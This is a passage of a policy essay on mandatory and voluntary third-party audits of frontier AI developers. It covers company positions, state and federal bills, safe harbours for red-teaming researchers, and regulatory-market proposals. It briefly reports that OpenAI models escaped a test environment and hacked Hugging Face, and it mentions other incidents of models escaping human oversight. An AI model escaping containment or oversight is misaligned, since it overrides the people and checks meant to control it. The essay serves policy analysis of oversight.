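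Anthropic (2026), in its Advanced AI Framework, proposes that developers publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months and that an independent evaluator read the unredacted version. The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether the redactions were appropriate, whether they mattered, and whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. Under the framework, a member of the public should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. Only someone who has read both the public and unredacted versions can check that, so a disclosure rule alone can't enforce it.

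The Illinois law is similar. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it lets auditors see everything reasonably necessary for their work, lets state officials read the auditors' reports, and requires developers to publish high-level summaries.

Qualified researchers with a legal right of access could find much of the same evidence. But they would choose which companies to examine, and might never examine some of them.

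### Careful companies and their rivals

Safety work can slow a company down. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then tightened security around training and testing, and said this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A rival that skipped such work could release its next model sooner.

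Companies might all want to take precautions but fear being the only one to do so. In *The Launch of AVERI*, the post announcing his new non-profit institute, Brundage writes that competitors need to trust one another to follow common standards, "so no one can get ahead by cutting corners". Audits can provide that trust by showing each company that the others have followed the rules, without revealing their secrets. Anthropic made a related point in 2024, saying that testing would have to cover everyone developing frontier systems.

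The argument works only if the auditors apply a common standard. Under a compliance audit like the one in Illinois, a company with a weak framework could still undercut its rivals. An assessment of the safeguards themselves, as in the original FRONTIER Act, would protect careful companies better. Neither kind of audit would restrain a developer outside the law's reach. Lehane accepts this and also wants compatible standards abroad.

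### The developers that stay out

Suppose three developers sell similar models and audits are voluntary. The first expects no bad findings from an audit. The second expects bad findings to cost it 20 in repairs and delays, and the third expects them to cost it 80. Customers will pay 30 more in total for an audited product. Ignoring the auditor's fee, the first developer would gain 30 by volunteering, the second would gain 10, and the third would lose 50.

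| Developer | Expected cost of bad findings | Net gain if customers pay 30 more | Net gain if customers pay 90 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Second | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Third | 80 | −50 | 10 |

At a premium of 30, the first two developers volunteer for audits, but the third, which has the most serious problems, does not. A government that looked only at the number of audits might still be satisfied, since two-thirds of the market has been audited.

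An opponent of mandatory audits can reply that customers will see that two companies have volunteered, suspect the third is hiding something, and offer less for its product. If they offer 60 less, the gap between audited and unaudited products grows from 30 to 90, and the third developer now gains 10 by volunteering. Economists call this process unravelling. If it works, even the worst company will choose to be audited without a law requiring it.

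For that to happen, customers must be able to tell why a developer hasn't been audited. It might have declined because its model is dangerous, because it fears leaks, or because it can't find a qualified auditor. Customers who can't tell these reasons apart will mark the product down by less than 60. The third developer could also buy a lenient review and call it an audit, and many customers wouldn't know the difference.

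Unravelling also fails when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose the third developer's model is excellent at writing software but would also help a criminal shut down a hospital. A software company choosing between models may know this and still pay full price, because the hospital and its patients would suffer the damage. The premium stays near 30 and the third developer stays out. This is the more serious failure for frontier models, because the recent laws and bills on them are mainly about catastrophic risks to the public.

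A requirement would force the third developer to face an auditor's findings or fix the problems before the audit. It would add little for the other two, which had volunteered for audits. The effect of a requirement therefore depends on how many real developers resemble the third, and on whether a reluctant company can satisfy the law with a weak audit.

### What Brundage and colleagues ask of the law

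A government can try to raise the 30 in the example without requiring audits. Brundage and colleagues mostly take this approach. They want audits of frontier developers to become normal, but none of their eight recommended next steps is a general legal duty to undergo one.

Brundage and colleagues ask policymakers for four things:

- A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.
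- Safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow established good practice.
- Clear decisions on whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and a rule that frontier companies selling to government must have explicit cover for those risks.
- Audit requirements in government purchasing, with especially strong ones for uses such as health and defence.

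They leave other work largely to the private sector. Companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for checks on the quality of audits, and people in the evaluation field would set up an accreditation programme. The most advanced developers would try more demanding audits with help from researchers and governments.

Brundage expects private pressure to increase demand for audits. He told Kahn that businesses that buy AI models may insist on an audit and that insurers may refuse cover without one. Investors may want audits too, since a listed AI company that had skipped them could face shareholder lawsuits after a disaster.

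In the three-developer example, government purchasing raises the premium for audited products. If public contracts open only to those products were worth another 60 to the third developer, it would volunteer for an audit. Insurance could also deal with harm to outsiders, but only where the developer would have to pay for that harm. If the hospital couldn't sue successfully, the insurer would have little reason to consider harm to it. And a developer that neither sells to the government nor buys insurance could still decline an audit.

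Brundage stops short of demanding as many audits as possible because he worries that unrealistic deadlines would lead auditors to produce many poor audits for profit.

### How AI companies came to ask for a requirement

Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability*, a 2023 submission to a US government agency, proposed requiring external red teaming before the release of advanced models. Red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic wanted good options for such testing to exist before the requirement took effect. The California committee describes the company as moving from careful experiments in 2024 to binding rules in 2026, which is broadly right, though the company had already asked for a mandate in 2023.

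By March 2024 Anthropic was more cautious. It still expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought that nobody yet knew which standards would work and that building a prototype was the way to find out. Companies would first do practice runs. Later, a quick automated test would screen models, designed to raise false alarms rather than miss a danger, and human experts would examine any model it flagged. The law would require only a small set of tests, in areas where companies had poor incentives to regulate themselves.

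In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required transparency rather than audits. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the form of the risks was still unclear in 2023 and 2024, so a detailed law could easily have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He says the company had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. He thinks that when a list of requirements is fixed, those that turn out to matter very little could easily take up 95% of the effort. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, for similar reasons.

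By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had arrived. His main example was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an Anthropic summary published with his essay, reports that the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He now compares frontier models to aircraft and wants a qualified third party to test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic's framework would give developers only six months after a law is enacted to engage an evaluator.

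Mythos is good evidence that at least one of these dangers is real. It doesn't show that auditors can now measure all four well, and a law written in 2026 could still make auditors spend their time on the wrong tests. Anthropic's proposal makes this less likely by keeping the list of risks short and having an agency review, at least once a year, which developers the law covers.

Supporters of audits also disagree about what should happen after a bad audit result. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release. Brundage thinks requiring developers to get government approval before deployment will "rarely if ever be the right approach for AI".

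OpenAI changed its position faster. In 2025 it lobbied against California's SB 53, and that August it warned the state's governor that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). Its 2026 policy blueprint included independent assessment and auditing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, describes this as part of a bargain in which Congress would adopt national rules and override state laws on frontier safety.

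On September 9, 2026, Lehane wrote that AI's growing role in AI research called for more than voluntary commitments. That day, OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including the two on auditors. Lehane said the company had previously declined to endorse some of the four but reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. Six days later, he backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its audit requirement. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was OpenAI's first support for a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

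On September 16, twenty organisations asked for more in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate, calling for compulsory, independent audits. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and pointed to that summer's incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight. They also wanted the government, not companies, to set binding safety standards, which would give auditors something firmer to check than a company's own promises. Unlike OpenAI in its blueprint, they asked Congress to leave states free to pass stronger laws.

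### Whether rivals would bear the cost

Critics suspect that large companies ask for regulation to burden smaller competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) points out that a well-resourced frontier developer already does everything on OpenAI's list of proposed duties. A small company would have to build a department to meet the same standard. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra rules OpenAI wanted in California could become a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI made much the same argument when it opposed state rules in 2025: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

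Anthropic faces the same suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would draw accusations of trying to lock in the company's dominance. Anthropic itself warned in 2024 that accurate but hard-to-run tests would favour companies with more resources.

Most recent proposals exempt small companies. The Illinois audit requirement starts at $500 million in annual revenue. "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold," Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, says the bill covers only a "handful of companies," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

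Thresholds protect a new company with ten employees but offer less protection to a serious challenger. If an audit and the preparation for it cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1% of it, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. Some thresholds also count spending, so Anthropic's framework would cover a developer with hardly any revenue if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and trained a large enough model. Such a company can afford an auditor, but it is also the kind of rival that might overtake Anthropic.

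The companies' positions on specific clauses are better evidence of their motives than their general statements. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a provision that would require an independent review of frontier models' catastrophic risks every 120 days. It would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic supported the provision. OpenAI objected that such frequent reviews would delay models that help defend against cyberattacks, and said it preferred an annual audit like Illinois's. Google also opposed Anthropic's position, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

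Since small companies would be exempt, the main costs of the Massachusetts provision would fall on its largest supporters and opponents. Anthropic's support is therefore hard to explain as an attack on start-ups, though the company might still gain if it could meet the schedule more cheaply than OpenAI or Google. OpenAI's objection suggests it supports audits up to a certain cost. In September, Lehane still listed independent audits in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI supported, so the company seems to object to frequent risk assessments rather than to audits as such. Its concern about delay deserves some weight, but the provision would not let the state halt development over a bad review, so any delay would presumably come from the review itself.

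Neither company has been entirely consistent. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally backs Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules, while OpenAI's policy staff endorse several of those rules. On blocking releases, Anthropic's leaked bill is weaker than Amodei's essay because the government would have to go to court first. But in June Anthropic had already listed court enforcement as one way to prevent government overreach, alongside options that would give an agency more direct power.

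Commercial motives are a reason to examine who pays and how often, but they don't make a developer's self-assessment more reliable. Kimura himself thinks the extra safeguards could both give OpenAI an advantage and be necessary.

The Massachusetts provision may never become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the provision is part of an economic development bill, and that the House version has no AI provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on the bill since July 30. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass a common text by January 5, 2027.

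## The case for protecting independent evaluators instead

Some academics and civil society groups want more outside scrutiny of AI but would rather protect independent evaluators than order companies to hire auditors. They fear that an official audit will cover only the questions that a legislature or a company thought to ask, and they want researchers to be free to ask others. Supporters of private governance worry instead that governments are too slow to write good technical rules. They want companies to volunteer for checks by competing private bodies in return for a reward, such as a better reputation or fewer lawsuits.

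The academics want a "safe harbour" that would shield researchers from AI companies, whereas some private-governance proposals use the same phrase for one that would shield AI companies from people their products have harmed.

### What an official audit leaves out

A law that requires an audit has to specify what the auditor checks. New York City's rule on hiring tools requires a bias audit, so an employer can comply without learning whether its tool picks good workers. Raji and colleagues describe a similar problem with audits that companies control. Critics have faulted Twitter, Facebook and HireVue for focusing on fairness while neglecting privacy, misinformation and whether the product works, all of which are harder to measure.

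A good result on a narrow question can also distract from a larger one. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, claimed that its system was "100% accurate" across demographic groups, using a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim was irrelevant to the lawsuits over how Clearview had collected its photographs.

Raji and colleagues also think that audits planned around customers and regulators tend to miss other people's concerns. A company that sells software to the police will naturally attend to what officers need, but the people they police may have different complaints. Outsiders can investigate those complaints and recheck problems that a company considers resolved. Repeated outside audits showed that Facebook was still discriminating in how it delivered job and housing ads after it had said it would stop.

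Outsiders have blind spots too. Academics may prefer questions new enough to publish, which is one reason Raji and colleagues want journalists, law firms and campaign groups to have access as well. They also suggest a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, to direct auditors to problems nobody had planned to test for. Complaints have been a useful guide in other fields, such as nursing homes, where they predicted how homes would perform at later inspections. But people in poorer areas are less likely to complain about the state of their streets, so a reporting system for AI would probably miss some of the people whose reports are most needed.

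### Companies' rules for outside testers

Testing a model's safeguards usually means trying to break them. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, an evaluator has to ask it, and the company's terms of service probably forbid the question. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. They found that the terms for popular AI systems generally prohibited this kind of testing and let the company close a tester's account or take legal action.

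Anthropic, Meta and, at first, OpenAI had safe harbours only for traditional security research, such as finding a way into another user's account. These did not protect someone who got a model to produce hate speech in order to show that it could. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere permitted adversarial tests as long as the tester reported any output that broke its rules. Longpre and colleagues found that only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process for people who had lost their accounts.

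The evidence that companies used these powers against researchers is thinner. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withhold most of the details to keep those researchers anonymous. Their main example is the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. It gave no refunds for such suspensions, which soon cost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts.

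Longpre and colleagues also gathered impressions from informal discussions with other researchers. Some chose milder subjects than they thought important, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2 because they could download it and test it without an account that a company could close. These reports came from people who had gone ahead with their research, so they leave out anyone the rules deterred completely. But Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and the terms may have frightened researchers more than the company's conduct justified.

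### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company agrees not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Two US laws could otherwise support a lawsuit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers accessing a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers breaking the technical locks on copyrighted material. The company would declare good-faith research authorised and waive the parts of its terms that forbid it.

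Under a technical safe harbour, the company agrees not to penalise a researcher's account. Researchers need this as well as a promise not to sue, which is of little use if the company closes their account soon after testing begins. In return for both protections, researchers would have to test only the systems the company lists, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details confidential for 90 days.

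The protection is worth little if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. For lawsuits, Longpre and colleagues want the question left to a court, which would look at what the researcher did and whether it followed the rules. For accounts, they offer two options:

- Universities, non-profits or a public body could approve researchers in advance and give them access to the model. Each institution would answer for any misuse by the people it approved.
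- The company could keep control of accounts but run an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. Researchers could register their plans beforehand, which would help reviewers tell a tester from a criminal.

Both options favour people with a recognised employer. One criterion in the paper's sketch of an appeals process is whether the account belongs to a recognised academic or research institution. Southen, an artist, might not have qualified.

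A company's promise can't prevent a criminal prosecution. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures may commit a crime if it does. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask governments for clear guidelines and, where appropriate, a safe harbour in law. A change in prosecution policy might be enough. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, though that policy wasn't written with tests of a model's behaviour in mind.

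OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and in January 2024 extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues thought the new wording still left some doubt about which activities it protected. Like the narrower promise in the EU's code of practice, this protection depends on a company choosing to offer it.

Critics may worry that a safe harbour would give criminals an excuse. Longpre and colleagues reply that anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose the protection, so companies could act against misuse as they do now. This is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less convincing for account closures, because a company that hesitates to close an account may let real misuse continue while it checks. Longpre and colleagues concede that these trade-offs need more evidence.

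### Protection without access

A safe harbour helps only with systems that researchers can already reach. Northpointe protected the COMPAS formula by declining to share its calculations, so it had no need to sue ProPublica. A frontier model that a company uses only in-house is even harder to reach, since outsiders have no accounts for a safe harbour to protect. Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal for models already on the market, and describe a technical safe harbour as a precondition for earlier or deeper access.

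Even invited evaluators may have little control. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. They asked who designed each test and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access it relied on. Evaluators who controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence.

The same study describes a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running any models. Adan and colleagues accept that Kenya might still have been able to repeat the test alone. Twelve projects on one continent also provide limited evidence about well-funded evaluators in California. But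 those evaluators face a similar difficulty if they rely on free credits or special access that a developer can withdraw.

Raji and colleagues call the lack of access the most significant weakness in AI auditing, and they ask for much more than protection from lawsuits. They want an oversight board to vet auditors and help set the scope of their work, and a registry with at least a summary of every audit so that companies couldn't hide bad results. Auditors could use a controlled channel to protect trade secrets, as NIST already does in its face recognition tests, where companies run their models through a special interface.

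Raji and colleagues deliberately leave open whether these changes should come through legislation, regulation or self-regulation. Parts of the plan would probably have to be required by law, because a company that refuses to let auditors in is unlikely to volunteer for a public registry. Raji and colleagues object to audits in which the company controls the scope and decides what stays secret, and many of their proposals would strengthen an audit requirement.

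### Regulatory markets

Supporters of private governance start from the difficulty of writing technical rules for AI. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments lack the technical skill to keep up with AI. They also object to handing the job to industry standards bodies, because engineers then settle questions that the public should decide. An ISO document on bias, for example, offers statistical measures of it, but courts and legislatures have to decide which differences in treatment are unlawful. The public also has to pay to read such documents. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022.

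Their solution, which they first set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), divides the work between the state and private regulators:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods will achieve the result.
3. Every company covered by the rules must hire one of these regulators, but may choose among them and switch.
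4. The government measures the results and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that falls short.

One regulator might search a car maker's driving data for risky behaviour, while another might require changes to the software. Companies would choose between regulators on cost and convenience, and licensing would keep quality from falling. Hadfield and Clark expect the competition to attract investment in better ways of checking AI, which they don't think public agencies are good at inventing. A regulator could also seek licences in several countries, so a company could enter all those markets under one set of checks.

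Later voluntary schemes borrow from this design, but Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy the service, while letting them choose the supplier.

They also apply it to the risk that a frontier model might help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company. To get a licence, a red-teaming company would have to convince an expert group that its work "warrants high confidence" that the developer's model would not give such help. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and review that standard as testing improved.

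The plan looks weaker for preventing biological attacks than for preventing car crashes. A government can count crashes and see which companies' clients have too many, but it can't wait for a biological attack to find out which red-teaming company was careless. It has to judge the testing methods directly, which takes much of the technical skill that Hadfield and Clark think governments lack. An expert group could supply some of that skill, but it would then be doing much of the regulating.

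### Certification in return for fewer lawsuits

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites Hadfield and Clark's work as a main inspiration but makes the scheme voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that chose to join and met the standards would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over customers' misuse of its models.

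If a criminal used a certified model to rob a bank's customers, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would remain liable if its model escaped from a test and defrauded people. Laws on civil rights and consumer protection would still apply.

Ball defends the trade by comparing AI with telephones and electricity. A victim of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks the case for protecting a developer of general intelligence is stronger, because almost any human act might count as a foreseeable use of it. He also thinks lawsuits are a poor way to set safety standards. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the rules one case at a time, and victims receive only about half the money that US tort cases produce. By his account, the US compensation scheme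 for vaccine injuries delivers 85% to victims. But that scheme gives injured people another way to get compensation, and the outline of Ball's proposal doesn't include one.

When companies can choose who certifies them, they may choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission revoked a certifier's licence, every developer it had certified would lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. A careful company would have reason to avoid a lax certifier. Ball calls this a "blunt instrument" and intends it for serious misconduct. It might be too blunt to use if there were only two or three certifiers, since revoking one licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits.

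The reward also depends on how much a developer fears being sued. Say certification costs $10 million a year. A developer that expects to lose $40 million a year in lawsuits over misuse will join. If courts decide that developers are rarely responsible for their customers' crimes, the expected loss might fall to $2 million, and the developer will leave. So the scheme attracts the most companies when the threat of lawsuits already gives them a strong reason to be careful.

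Ball suggests some compromises, such as limiting full protection to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that figure, a certified developer might get only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. He admits that some companies might not join if the protection were weaker.

### Fathom and SB 813

Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored SB 813, which brought a similar idea to the California legislature. In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Fathom's chief strategy officer, Andrew Freedman, says the idea came from research into how the United States had governed earlier new technologies. The first version of the bill called the private certifiers multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), and later drafts renamed them independent verification organizations.

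The March 2025 version gave certified developers a defence even when no customer had misused their AI, which was more protection than Ball proposed. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, so the defence could have covered a reckless developer.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) objected that immunity gives companies less reason to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses that others caused. It also criticised the checks on certifiers, because each MRO would have audited its own independence from the AI industry and the state Attorney General could not have changed its plan for certifying companies. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to become MROs. It was therefore asking the state to create a legal benefit that it hoped to hand out itself.

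The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* was more favorable. The free-market think tank liked the prospect of a predictable, voluntary framework that avoided heavy-handed regulation, but it warned legislators to be careful about who would certify that companies were making a good-faith effort.

The committee passed the bill 10 to 0 in April 2025. By January 2026, a summary of the bill by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) no longer listed any defence against lawsuits. TechNet, a technology industry group, then complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". Removing the defence answered the strongest objection to the bill, but it also took away the main reason for a company to seek certification. The enacted law does not include the defence.

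### Who would ask for a voluntary audit

If audits don't protect developers from lawsuits, supporters of voluntary audits have to find another source of demand for them. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that markets already govern AI to some extent by measuring and pricing its risks, and that governments can build on this. Ball expects reputation to matter most to developers that sell to banks and other companies in regulated industries, and thinks it could influence them more than an ordinary fine would.

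Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* is less optimistic about the present. The non-profit, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, says demand for independent assurance comes from regulation, liability or market expectations, and finds that demand is still lower than the value of assurance warrants. It expects insurance to help eventually, but insurers need good assurance before they can make full use of it, so they can't easily create the demand needed to fund it.

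Partnership on AI notes that insurance mainly covers legal liability, so two of the proposed rewards conflict. If certification protects a developer from lawsuits over misuse, the developer has less need to insure against them, and its insurer has less reason to demand thorough tests.

Fathom's examples show how much a voluntary scheme depends on demand. It compared the SB 813 scheme to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes US accounting rules, and to LEED, a label for environmentally friendly buildings. But US law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, so the accounting board is better evidence for private standards than for voluntary audits. LEED is closer to what Fathom wanted, but landlords can advertise the label and tenants can pay more for it, while the potential victims of a cyberattack have no similar way to reward a careful developer.

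Ball reasonably replies that a voluntary scheme is a fairly low-risk experiment. Companies could compare it with the existing system of lawsuits and choose whichever they preferred. If none joined, legislators would learn that the reward was too small. In the meantime, though, the scheme would give them no information about the safety of the companies that stayed out.

### Leicht's proposal for secured access

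Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, proposed in September 2026 that the US government itself secure access for outside evaluators. After a serious incident, the government could send them into a company to find out what happened and what should change. A few would also work continuously inside each frontier developer, where they could read internal messages, examine logs and question executives.

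Leicht thinks voluntary access has already proved inadequate. He complains that when a developer invited evaluators to investigate an incident, they got only six days and then had to explain publicly what they hadn't been allowed to do. He wants continuous oversight because developers may make some of the most important decisions, such as how to set up a training run, long before there is a finished model to test.

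Leicht prefers independent evaluators to government staff for several reasons. The government has too few experts, and an agency that trained more might lose control of AI policy to a rival department. Evaluators already have good relations with the companies' safety teams. He also dislikes the idea of officials sitting inside private companies, and calls his preference for a layer of separation "fundamentally a libertarian impulse".

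Leicht would rather do all this by law, perhaps using much of the FRONTIER Act's language, but he doubts that Congress will act in time. Until it does, the White House could simply tell companies to admit the evaluators. He expects them to obey, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't want to endanger their plans to go public. He calls this objectionable and accepts that it would give the executive great power, but he thinks it is probably the only trade available.

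Leicht's plan would give evaluators access to systems that a safe harbour can't open, and it wouldn't depend on customers asking for audits. It would also resemble a requirement in practice, since companies would admit evaluators for fear of what the government might do if they refused. Leicht relies on this pressure to keep the evaluators independent. Evaluators who need a company's invitation have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and he expects them to become tougher once the government guarantees their access. But evaluators who worked mainly at the government's request would have less freedom to choose their own questions, which is what the academics most wanted to protect. The government would also have few evaluators to send. Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job and thinks Apollo Research, another evaluator, is still developing that ability.

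## The case for dividing the work by type of audit

People who want audit requirements tend to picture an inspector checking a company against a rule, while people who want safe harbours tend to picture a researcher finding a problem that nobody expected. Each policy may suit the kind of audit its supporters have in mind. If so, a government should require some audits, protect others and carry out a few itself. Bogen concludes that no single group of auditors, scope or degree of independence can achieve everything people want from AI audits.

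Most governments have not divided the work this way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions in laws, bills and guidance. Of these, ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, including some that offer a choice between the two.

### Three questions

To decide which audits to require, a legislator can ask three things about each type:

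1. Can anyone write down the criterion in advance?
2. Does the work need access that only law can compel?
3. Does it need freedom to look where nobody asked?

A written criterion makes a requirement enforceable. If a law requires employers to report how often a hiring tool advances men and women, two competent auditors with the same data should get the same answer, and a court can tell whether the employer complied. If a law requires only that someone look for harms, a company can comply with a quick look. Bogen finds that tests against a defined standard are good at forcing action, such as a repair or a ban on sale. But a metric that regulators choose too early can hide important problems.

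Access matters because, although anyone can question a public chatbot, only the developer has some of the evidence, such as its security logs and the models its staff use in-house. If a company refuses access, a law can order an audit, but it can also give researchers or investigators a right to see the evidence. Having to compel access therefore does not always mean that the state should order regular audits.

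Auditors most need freedom when nobody knows what the problem is. Bogen describes a study in which social scientists worked with the developers of an AI healthcare system to observe, without a fixed list of questions, what happened when a hospital adopted it. They found that much depended on the nurses, who interpreted the system's recommendations and explained them to others. An auditor with a checklist would probably have tested the recommendations and missed the nurses' role.

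A requirement therefore works best where lawmakers can write the criterion and the auditor needs little freedom, while enabling measures work best in the opposite case. If the evidence is inside a company and nobody can say beforehand what to look for, the state needs the power to investigate.

| Type of audit | Can anyone write the criterion in advance? | Does it need access that only law can compel? | Does it need freedom to look where nobody asked? | What the state should do |
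|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Yes | Yes, to internal records and staff | Little | Require it and supervise private auditors |
| Security audit | Mostly | Yes, to networks and buildings | Some, to imitate an attacker | Require it and protect outsiders who report flaws |
| Bias audit of a decision system | For a ratio, yes; for fairness, no | For real outcomes, yes; for covert tests, no | Some | Require basic figures and protect covert testers |
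| Dangerous-capability test | For the danger, yes; for the test, only for a while | Often | Some | Require outside tests for named dangers, with state testers for the most sensitive |
| Investigation after an incident | No | Yes | Yes, wherever the evidence leads | Create a power to send in investigators |
| Open-ended search for unknown harms | No | Sometimes, to data on how people use a system | Yes | Protect it, fund it and open some data |

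### The hard cases

A law can require a bias audit by specifying a ratio, but someone still has to choose which groups to compare and, as in the dispute over COMPAS, which kind of equality matters. A law can reasonably require the figures, since only employers and their suppliers have data on the real outcomes, but it shouldn't let a company present a good ratio as proof that its tool is fair. Covert tests with fictitious applicants can check for problems the ratio misses, and they depend on a safe harbour.

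Lawmakers can specify which dangerous capabilities to test for, but any test they prescribe will soon need to change. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Hacking exercises may likewise reward skill at puzzles. An uplift test is more direct because it compares what people can do with and without the model. Yet *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found such tests in only two documents, the EU's code of practice and a 2024 British paper on evaluations. A law that named the dangers and required competent outside testing, but let testers change their methods, would stay useful longer than one that prescribed a particular exercise.

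Red teaming can belong to more than one row of the table. Bogen points out that a team testing a known safeguard may need specialists and a fixed procedure, whereas a team looking for unforeseen harms needs many kinds of people who are free to test as they like. A law that requires only "red teaming" lets the company choose which kind to do.

The only criterion anyone can set for an audit after an incident is that it find out what happened. The company has the logs and a motive to limit the inquiry. British financial regulation offers a model, in which the Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person" at the firm's expense. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar power for AI, though lawmakers would have to define what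 triggers it. A company could not refuse such a review, but most companies would never face one.

The case for enabling audits rather than requiring them is clearest for open-ended searches. Bogen notes that without standard methods it is hard to tell whether a search was adequate, and that an institution searching its own products can avoid awkward subjects. Requiring companies to search would make this avoidance worse, because every company would have to produce a report and few would want to find problems. Independent researchers have less reason to avoid awkward subjects, and others can repeat their work.

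### What nine other audit regimes suggest

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) ask which audits of advanced AI a public body should carry out and which it can leave to private firms. They compare nine audit regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU. The regimes cover areas such as aircraft certification, nuclear plant cybersecurity, radio devices and company accounts.

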